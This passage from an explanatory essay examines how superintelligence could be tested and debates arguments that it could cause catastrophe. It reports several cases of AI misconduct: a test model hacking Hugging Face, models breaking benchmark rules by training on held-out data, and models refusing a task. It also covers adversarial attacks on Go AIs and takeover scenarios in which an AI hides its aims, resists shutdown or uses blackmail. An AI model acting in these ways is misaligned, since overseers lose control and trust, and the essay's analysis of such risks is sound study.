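Here q_A is the AI's average score in the family, on a scale from 0 to 1, and q_H is the experts' average. The family has n tasks, and s is the standard deviation, across those tasks, of the gap between the AI's score and the experts'. The denominator is the standard error, which is roughly how far the average gap could be off by chance. The AI wins a family if its margin reaches a threshold published in advance, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage is the share of families the AI wins.

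Suppose the contract-law family has 25 tasks. The AI averages 0.80, the lawyers average 0.74, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15 / √25 = 0.03. The margin is therefore 0.06 / 0.03 = 2, so the AI wins the family.

The word "margin" is misleading because this number measures how sure we are that the AI is better, and we can learn little from it about how much better the AI is. With 10,000 tasks in the family, a lead of 0.003 would also give a margin of 2. The rule tests only for statistical significance, so a tester who wants a large lead must also set a minimum gap.

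For superintelligence, Chojecki requires both coverage of at least 95% and a sufficient margin in every family. The second condition makes the first redundant, since an AI that wins every family has 100% coverage. Chojecki acknowledges this in a remark and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". Requiring a win in every family makes the test much harder to pass than requiring wins in 95% of them. For example, suppose an AI is better than the experts in all 20 families of a battery, with a true margin of 3 in each. If luck moves each measured margin up or down by about 1, the AI has an 84% chance of winning any given family but only about a 3% chance of winning all 20. If 19 wins were enough, its chance would still be only 15%.

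Using more tasks would fix this. Four times as many in each family would double the true margin to 6, and the AI would then almost certainly win all 20. Chojecki's minimum of five tasks per family is too few, because the margin would then have to be about 2.8 to give the 95% confidence that he attributes to a margin of 2.

To pass Chojecki's test, an AI must meet five further conditions, including low cost, skill at coordinating with other agents and a record of improving itself without help. Most of these have little to do with outperforming people. A system that beat every expert at every task but never improved itself would fail the test, although it would satisfy nearly every definition of superintelligence in use.

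### Repeated trials and the arithmetic of "every"

If an AI has a 98% chance of beating the best human at any given task, and the results are independent, its chance of winning all of 100 tasks is 0.98^100, or about 13%. To have an even chance of winning all 100, it would need to win each task 99.3% of the time. For a 95% chance, it would need 99.95%.

Results are rarely independent, which raises the AI's chance of winning every task. If all its losses came from one fault that made it lose every task on 2% of days, it would win all 100 tasks on the other 98%. The true chance of winning all 100 probably lies between 13%, the figure for independent results, and 98%. A tester can only find out where by running the whole set many times.

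Proving such high rates takes many trials. An AI that wins all 100 of its trials could still have a true failure rate of 3%, because an AI with that rate would win 100 in a row about one time in 20. Showing that an AI fails less than once in 2,000 attempts at a single task takes about 6,000 straight wins. Testing 100 tasks this way would take about 600,000 contests, each with a human result for comparison.

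In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested AI models repeatedly on questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Each original had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge and embarrassing for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from spring 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

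The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries, they solved every family at least once, so they had the ability to solve every family. But they averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly on every try. The best model reached 92.4%, while the weakest models fell below 20%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

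These results also show that the errors are concentrated in particular families. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors were spread evenly, it would get sixteen answers in a row correct (four tries at each of four versions) only 61% of the time. The leading models do so much more often. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

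The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because its authors chose questions that a model had already got wrong. People would not score 100% either, since anyone can miscount mugs on the fourth try. But the exam does show that a score based on one try per question can miss a weakness that matters to anyone hoping to leave a system unsupervised.

### Searching for failures: the Go programs

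A random sample of tasks can completely miss a weakness that ordinary tasks never expose. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within a few years free programs such as KataGo were better than any human champion.

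In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played terribly by normal standards and amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play.

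No ordinary match would have exposed this. KataGo could have played professionals for years without losing, because no sensible player would try such moves.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two others, which were repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. All three gave some protection against the old attack, but newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the repaired programs, respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. These results are discouraging because such a fault should be easy to fix in Go, where the rules never change and the programs spend their whole training playing against an opponent.

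Whether KataGo outperforms humans therefore depends on whether the humans may study it first. Professional chess players prepare for their opponents, so it seems fair to allow this. But people found the ring only by training another AI, so a test that barred human players from using AI would have missed it. In contests against an opponent, an AI should count as superintelligent only if it still wins after skilled people have spent time trying to find ways to beat it, using any tools they like. Google is running a small version of this for Humanity's First Exam. Its announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

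The search should also cover wins that the AI got by breaking the rules. After each run, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check whether the model had broken the rules to get its score, and they confirmed every suspected case by hand. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data reserved for checking the result. They found none of this in the official submissions of the best current models.

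### SuperARC and tests without human scores

All these methods need people who can write the questions, mark the answers and set a score for the AI to beat. Finding such people gets harder as AI improves, because nobody can provide a human baseline for a task that no human can do. Some researchers have tried to test AI without a human baseline.

The best known of these attempts is SuperARC, which a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London published in 2026. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that flawlessly picks out the key features of data and predicts whatever can be predicted. By his definition it must be "superhuman and flawless", so humans cannot be superintelligent. He does not measure AI against human scores because he thinks people are too bad at logic and arithmetic to be a good standard,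 and he suspects that companies tune their models to tests made for people.

His test treats compression as a sign of understanding. A million digits that go 010101 and so on can be replaced by the instruction "write 01 half a million times". Anyone who finds that instruction has found the pattern and can continue it. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, gave language models short sequences of digits and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is:

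$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

- ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model gave a correct formula that really describes a pattern.
- ρ₂ is the share for which it only listed the positions of the 1s. This counts for a tenth as much.
- ρ₃ is the share for which it simply printed the sequence back, which counts for a hundredth.
- The δ terms lie between 0 and 1 and are higher when the formulas are more compact.

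A perfect score is 1. The highest-scoring language model, GPT-4.5, got 0.042. It reproduced all 100 binary sequences, but only by listing the positions of the 1s, so its score was a tenth of its compactness, which was 0.419. Several models that printed every sequence back got about 0.008. Newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, got zero, with every answer marked wrong. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models are far from superintelligence and that new versions are often worse than old ones.

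It's hard to accept that conclusion. Any model that can write working software can print a short string of digits, so a zero probably reflects what the newer models attempted more than what they could do. The scoring also ranks a machine that only copies the string above a model that looks for a pattern and gets it wrong. Yet printing the string is often about the best answer available, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits. The models did much better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the authors left those out of the ranking because they thought the models were relying on memory.

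The SuperARC team's own pattern-finding method, which also serves as the standard for the test, got a perfect score of 1. The SuperARC paper presents it as an example of superintelligence in abstraction and prediction. The method can't draft a letter or plan a holiday, so a perfect score has little to do with outperforming people at nearly all tasks. The paper acknowledges that a system could excel at the test while lacking common sense and social intelligence.

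Hernández-Orallo (2026) also objects in *Artificiality's First Exam* that some sequences have more than one reasonable continuation. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if the nth letter appears n times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. Hernández-Orallo helped create a similar test in 1998, so he is not a neutral critic, but the example is convincing.

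Hernández-Orallo's own test tries to let examiners set questions that they could not answer themselves. The examiner writes down a rule and generates a sequence from it, which is much easier than working backwards from the sequence to the rule. For example, the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" follows the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A program checks that no rival rule of similar simplicity fits, then estimates the difficulty in bits, where each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the rule. Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of questions to twelve models, and they did worse as the estimated difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. A fairly small model could certify questions well beyond the strongest of the twelve. This is a promising way to compare systems that have all passed every human test, though it covers only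 one kind of problem and, like SuperARC, cannot show that an AI is better than people at anything else.

### Where AI was ahead and behind in late 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). He wrote that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged its construction to be completely new. An open problem provides an unusually strong human baseline, because every specialist in the field has had the chance to solve it and none has. But solving it is evidence about only one task, which the AI's developers were free to choose.

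In forecasting, professional humans and the best bots are roughly equal. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

AI has also overtaken the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt, so it reached the same result with less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is real but its size is uncertain. The tasks were also tidier than most research, with a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was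 about half as efficient as before, though with so few tasks that could be chance.

Even the strongest models had weaknesses that the experts didn't share. The best experts measured how much a result varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. None of the 540 AI submissions that the researchers classified contained a truly new idea, but none of the experts' did either. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused to do one of the eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn reasonably treated these refusals as missing data, but a test of whether an AI outperforms humans at *every* task would have to count them as losses.

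OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports weaker results on everyday research work. In October, its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Few firms would keep an employee who finished fewer than half of such tasks, though there is no human baseline for these figures and staff presumably fail at some of the tasks too.

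Vision is further behind. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and all of them failed the same 62% of the counting questions. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. They clicked and dragged accurately but misread what was on the screen, especially how far away things were. They often misread the results of their own actions too, so seeing those results didn't help them correct their mistakes.

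Robots are still worse than people at housework, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, which takes its robotics figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI report. Definitions of superintelligence limited to cognitive tasks exclude housework. Poor vision is harder to exclude, because reading a chart or checking a photograph is desk work.

On this evidence, no current system outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The remaining gaps would have surprised most people ten years ago, when counting mugs seemed much easier for a machine than settling a famous conjecture.

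### Detecting the threshold before an AI crosses it

The tests above can show that a system is superintelligent only after someone has built it, and by then the developer has already broken any ban on superintelligence. Legislators who want such a ban therefore need a way to predict when a system will reach the threshold, even if they set aside the separate question of whether it could be dangerous before then.

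Regulators could extrapolate from past scores. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models at choosing experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, an AI that started at 2.3 times the best expert would reach a legal limit of ten times in a little over six months, or between about four and eleven months given the uncertainty in the doubling time. A regulator that took a year to run a proper test would be too late even at the slowest of these rates.

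The answer depends heavily on what one measures, though. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to their speed in reaching them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of accelerating. At that rate, an increase of the same size would take over two and a half years. Both trends come from the same runs on the same eight tasks. Chojecki's theorem that a self-improving AI will reach superintelligence in finite time doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that every score keeps rising at some minimum rate until it passes.

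A regulator could instead watch for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, since that could accelerate all the other trends. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research, and think this modest measure might do disproportionate good. One such indicator, OpenAI's success rate on research tasks, doubled between March and October 2026. But OpenAI chooses the tasks, grades them and decides whether to publish the results.

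Spending more money on running an AI could make it cross the threshold with less warning than any trend suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn got a somewhat better result from Opus 5.0, about 1.4 times as efficient, by making it think for longer between experiments, which cost 53% more. The gain was within the range of chance, but a model that falls short in a cheap test might still pass in an expensive one, so a regulator should test with a generous budget.

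Failures also share causes. If an AI lost to people at 40 tasks for 40 unrelated reasons, engineers would have to fix them one by one, and everyone could see the number fall. But if it lost at 30 of them because it misreads pictures, a single advance in vision could fix most of the failures within one release. The errors in Humanity's First Exam are mostly of this kind, and Google reports significant progress on that exam in six months. The number of remaining failures is therefore a poor guide to how close a system is to outperforming humans at every task, unless one also knows why it fails.

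The pass rule for a ban should also differ from the one for a scientific claim. A scientist who announces superintelligence ought to prove it in every family of tasks, and will accept that a strict rule sometimes rejects a system that deserves to pass. In the example with 20 families, the strict rule rejected a truly superior AI 97% of the time, so a regulator using it would miss nearly every system it meant to ban. The regulator would do better to presume that a system is over the threshold unless its developer can show, with proper human baselines, that experts still clearly win at a stated number of important tasks. The regulator would have to run those contests itself, because a developer that may sell its model only if it loses to people has a strong incentive not to help it win.

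## Using the definition in an argument about catastrophe

Most people who want to ban superintelligence think that it could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. They give different reasons, but the argument usually has five premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. It could gain more power than humanity has, if it tried.
3. Its goals differ from ours in ways that lead it to try.
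4. People can't correct or stop it in time.
5. The result is a catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) divide the argument in much the same way in their philosophical review, *Artificial Intelligence*, but they also ask why people would build and deploy such a system despite the danger.

The definition of superintelligence helps only with premise 2. It doesn't establish whether anyone will build a superintelligence, what it would want, or how bad it would be to lose control of it. Nor does it support premise 4 by itself. A system that outperforms us at everything could outwit its overseers, but it would do so only if it wanted to resist correction, and the definition doesn't cover what it wants.

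The definition only partly supports even premise 2. An AI that outperformed people at strategy, persuasion and engineering would make better use of an army, a budget or a laboratory than we would, but it might not have any of these. The best chess program can't beat a beginner if it has only a king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. How much power a superintelligence could gain depends on its starting resources and its opponents as well as its intelligence.

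An AI that outperforms humans at every task would not necessarily be able to do everything. It could be a better oncologist than any human and still lose a patient whom no available treatment can save. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, find the same assumption in AI executives' predictions of a century of progress within a few years and among some of the industry's strongest critics.

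### The argument as Bostrom and Yudkowsky and Soares make it

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, so a brilliant AI might care only about making paperclips. He also argued that AIs with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival, because these help with nearly any goal. The first system to get far enough ahead could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage and override all opposition. Until then, it would have a reason to behave well, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

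He had a physical reason for expecting AI to get far ahead. As Carlsmith (2021) recounts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip completes about two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Signals in a computer can also travel about a million times faster than signals in a brain. These figures compare only the parts of each system, and one chip cycle accomplishes very little. But a supercomputer can also be the size of a warehouse, far larger than a brain that has to fit inside a skull.

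Yudkowsky and Soares believe that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, summarizes the case. It starts from the claim that AI won't stop at human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to being able to beat any human player. Larger human brains were hard to evolve because they need a wider birth canal, which makes it harder to walk upright. Engineers can often expand an AI's computing power just by adding more chips.

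MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, whether or not it had anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, and when an opponent blocks its plan, it finds another. People who want an AI to complete a year-long project in an unpredictable world need it to be just as persistent. But an AI that works around every obstacle would also treat people who try to change its goals or switch it off as obstacles.

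Developers would also have trouble choosing the AI's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and MIRI thinks it tends to produce aims that only roughly match what the developers wanted. Natural selection similarly favoured humans who left descendants, and we ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served us well until we invented junk food.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would win a conflict with us, and suggests picturing it as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than we do. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI expects them to defeat us because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

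This is a powerful argument, but MIRI makes premise 2 look easier to support than it is by defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". An AI with more economic and military capacity than humanity is more powerful than humanity almost by definition. But this definition makes premise 1 harder to support, because a company could build an AI that outperforms humans at every desk job without giving it the economic and military capacity the definition requires.

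### From better performance to more power

An AI without money, hands or a network connection would have very little power, however intelligent it was. MIRI accepts that people could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no connections, but points out that it would then be useless. Companies build AI to do things in the world, so they give it the access it needs.

An AI might only need to be able to talk to people to cause a catastrophe. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that an AI could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Carlsmith lists several ways an AI could get people to work for it, including payment, promises, persuasion and blackmail. An AI could also become powerful peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

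An AI can sometimes get access that nobody gave it. CBS News reports that a model OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Breaking into one company is far less than overpowering a state, but it shows that developers can't assume a system will have only the access they intended. The access they grant still matters a great deal, because a superintelligence that could only answer mathematicians' questions might have fewer routes to power than a weaker system that ran a bank's servers and payroll.

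Speed of thought also gives less of an advantage than MIRI's figure of 10,000 suggests, because much of science consists of waiting. A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows how much:

$$S = \frac{1}{w + \frac{1-w}{s}}$$

Here s is how many times faster the AI thinks, w is the share of a project's time spent waiting for the physical world, and S is how many times faster the whole project goes. Suppose people need ten years to develop a weapon and spend half of that time waiting for tests. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would still need just over five years. If waiting were only 1% of the time, the AI would finish in about five weeks. The argument therefore depends much more on how long the AI has to wait than on how fast it thinks.

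MIRI acknowledges this bottleneck and replies that a faster thinker would find ways to wait less. Designers of space probes can't test new designs often, so they plan carefully and run simulations. A superintelligence could do the same, and might prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run much faster. But Genewein and colleagues note that when a simulation isn't precise enough, even a superintelligence has to run the experiment in real time. Their examples are organisms, economies and societies, all of which a plan to take over the world would involve.

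Intelligence cannot fully make up for missing information. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately would then extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A superintelligence would have the same trouble predicting a panicking government's behavior a month ahead.

Genewein and colleagues list other limits that bind any system, including the speed of light, the minimum energy a computation needs, and mathematical questions that no program can settle. Because of these limits, a superintelligence couldn't do everything, but most of them are too far above human ability to protect us. For example, under the energy limit, known as Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device running on 20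 watts, about as much as a brain uses, could therefore in theory erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. By Carlsmith's figures, the brain's synapses pass on at most a few times 10¹⁷ signals a second. A bit and a signal aren't the same thing, but the first number is more than 10,000 times the second. Genewein and colleagues admit that it's hard to tell from their limits whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing.

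Most definitions compare an AI with unaided humans, but in a conflict it would face humans with the best tools they could get, including AI of their own. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* makes this point, and adds that whether the argument works depends on how much smarter the AI is, how much badly motivated AI there is, and how easily it can cause destruction. If defenders have systems nearly as good as the attacker's, they can find and fix most of the weak points first.

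They might still miss one, and one could be enough. Carlsmith adds that safe AI may cost more or perform worse than risky AI, which would put careful people at a disadvantage, and that misaligned systems with different goals might cooperate against humans. The defenders' AI may also share the misaligned systems' training methods and faults. The objection is strong if many systems improve at about the same pace and weak if a single system gets far ahead of the others.

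Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI could transform society, but they think it will do so only as fast as people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. AI therefore won't cure nearly all diseases quickly unless somebody also finds better ways to test drugs. In the earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor went further and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They expected AI's economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organizations mostly staying in control.

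This argument is stronger for the benefits of AI than for attacks by AI. A drug company has to wait for regulatory approval, but an AI trying to seize power wouldn't seek it. Slow institutions would still hinder such an AI indirectly, because it would have less to take over in an army or a power company that has barely adopted AI. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient to harm from AI that nobody managed to prevent, and they call this the most neglected defence.

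### Whether AI progress could run away

One system could leap ahead if AI improved very quickly once it was doing the research itself. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, or at least not much later. Suppose an AI takes a year to double its ability. If each further doubling takes half as long as the one before, the AI would complete any number of doublings within two years if nothing stopped it, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If every doubling takes a year, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take ten years. But if each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, ten take about 113 years.

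The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that runaway growth would happen, arguing that the assumptions behind it have too little support, partly because good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. They write that growth in finite systems usually slows and follows an S-shaped curve. But nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down, and AI could be well above human level by then.

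Recent trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper, spending on it rises 2.5 times and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25 and is rounded down to ten. Ability will grow explosively if it rises in proportion to computing power, but steadily if each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether leading AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. AI does much better on research tasks with an easily checked answer, so how well it can do AI research depends largely on how much of that research consists of such tasks.

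The argument for catastrophe can hold without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts less weight on very rapid growth than many earlier writers did, and considers futures in which many misaligned systems gain power gradually. Slower growth would, however, give people more time to notice a problem.

### Goals, correction and the outcome

Premise 3 requires a particular kind of difference in goals, since two neighbours can have different goals without either trying to seize the other's house. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind goals that an AI could always satisfy better with more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on their book's website, argues that a superintelligence with such goals would want to survive, gather resources and stop people from building a rival. Stopping a rival would be urgent, so the AI might have to act before it was ready. This might give humans a chance,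 because an AI that acted too early could lose and reveal the danger.

Bostrom's claim is only that any intelligence could in principle have any goal. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. But he doesn't expect an AI to become good just by becoming clever. A program that tries to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets smarter.

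A system could also satisfy the definition of superintelligence without having any lasting aims. It could draw up a better plan than any human whenever someone asked, then do nothing further. Carlsmith excludes such systems from his argument. MIRI would probably reply that customers want AI that carries out plans. That is true, but the danger would then depend on what people choose to build.

MIRI compares the possible goals of a superintelligence to lottery tickets, most of which lose. Not knowing which goal it will have is therefore no reason to put the chance of a good outcome at 50%. That's correct, but developers don't draw a goal at random from all possible goals, and their training presumably makes some far more likely than others. How much more likely is an empirical question about AI systems, and we can't use the definition of superintelligence to answer it.

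The case against premise 4 is that people usually respond to accidents. Carlsmith notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans. If AI systems began stealing money or seizing infrastructure, governments might recall products, pass laws or ban some systems. He also says this response could fail if progress is too fast, if competition pushes companies to keep using risky systems, or if an AI hides its aims for years. An AI could also keep so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet.

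MIRI thinks the early accidents would teach us too little, because an AI that could really take over would be in a new situation. Watching someone play a board game, where they have no real power, doesn't show whether they would abuse great power. When *The Problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one commenter disagreed. The commenter thought a takeover would look about three times less likely if people had about three years to work with near-human AI before it became clearly superintelligent. That figure is only one person's guess, but the length of this period is probably among the two sides' most important disagreements.

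Premise 5 is the easiest to accept, though a few people question it. Some optimists hope that a superintelligence would keep humans around to trade with, because the law of comparative advantage says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking what the weaker one has. People didn't go on trading with horses once cars could do their work. If the land that feeds a person could power machines that do more work than the person does, an AI that cared nothing for people would use the land for the machines.

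Losing control doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Humans might survive with little say over the future, or share power with AI under some compromise. Carlsmith also allows that AI systems might deserve moral concern and that sharing power with them could eventually be right. He objects to having that outcome forced on us before we understand it.

### Whether the danger starts below superintelligence

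The economist Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (March 2026) that an AI doesn't need to outperform humans at every task to take control. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart, yet humans dominate both. Smith also calls today's AI superintelligent because it can already do some mental work that no person can. This conflicts with the usual definition, but his argument about dominance doesn't depend on whether today's AI is superintelligent.

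Smith bets that current AI could defeat humanity if it had three more things: permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and full automation of everything needed to produce more AI. He admits he might be wrong, but doubts he would still be wrong three or four years later. These are major requirements. An AI that killed its engineers before it could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Smith points out that regulation could target these requirements, because withholding any one of them might be enough to keep people in control.

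Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, focuses more on particular skills. He told the NDTV World Summit in October 2026 that persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity would matter most in an AI that might not reliably follow human intentions. The combination is worrying because each skill makes up for a lack in the others. For example, hacking can give an AI the access it needs to carry out a strategy, without which the hacking would mostly cause disruption. Turner expects strategic thinking to improve as people give AI jobs such as running a company.

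Carlsmith's threshold is lower than superintelligence too. He requires an AI to outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. It could still be very bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. It must also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He admits that some systems above this threshold might not be very threatening, and doubts that any level of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

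An AI probably doesn't need to outperform humans at every task to cause a catastrophe. One that miscounts coffee mugs falls short of superintelligence on a strict definition, but it could pay someone to count them. But an AI that beats the best humans at 95 tasks out of 100 might still be worse at keeping a project on course for a year, and without that skill it would struggle to take over anything. A law that covers only AIs that outperform people at nearly all tasks could apply too late, while a law with a lower threshold would restrict some systems that pose no threat.

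### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's report is a useful historical example because he assigned a probability to every step of his argument. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report asks whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them.

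| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI above his threshold at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
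| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Small changes to the probabilities change the answer a lot. It would be 12% if each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, and under 2% if each were ten points lower. Someone who is now certain of the first premise but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith would get about 8%.

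Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also make a danger look too small. To judge the fifth premise, for example, you have to assume that AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage and then estimate what would happen next. Most people find it hard to keep that assumption in mind and may give a probability that better fits today's world. Estimates can also be too high, since a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable and says it matters less than the argument around it.

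MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. To reach 90%, six premises would need to average about 98% each. MIRI's leaders would probably object to splitting the argument up like this, because they think one cause, a superintelligence with the wrong goals, makes most of the later steps nearly inevitable. The gap between 5% and 90% therefore comes mostly from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from failure.

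### What the published estimates rest on

Several of the best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he also said that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

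Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", that an estimate of 1% would be very foolish, and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In a *Guardian* interview the next month, he put the risk at 10–20% over the coming decades. The news site Fakti reported that he meant this range to show the scale of the risk, not as a precise forecast. MIRI quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

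The numbers are harder to compare than they look, because people are estimating different things:

| Who | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | About 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None |
| Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Coming decades | None |
| Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None |
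| Tegmark | Way above 50% | Loss of control | Next few decades | An unrestrained race to build superintelligent robots |
| MIRI | Over 90% | Extinction | Not stated | No aggressive policy response soon |

Tegmark's figure is for losing control, which people might survive, and it assumes an unrestrained race. He could therefore give a much lower figure for extinction without contradicting himself. The figures also depend on the period they cover. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, and Turner's one in three would be about 4%.

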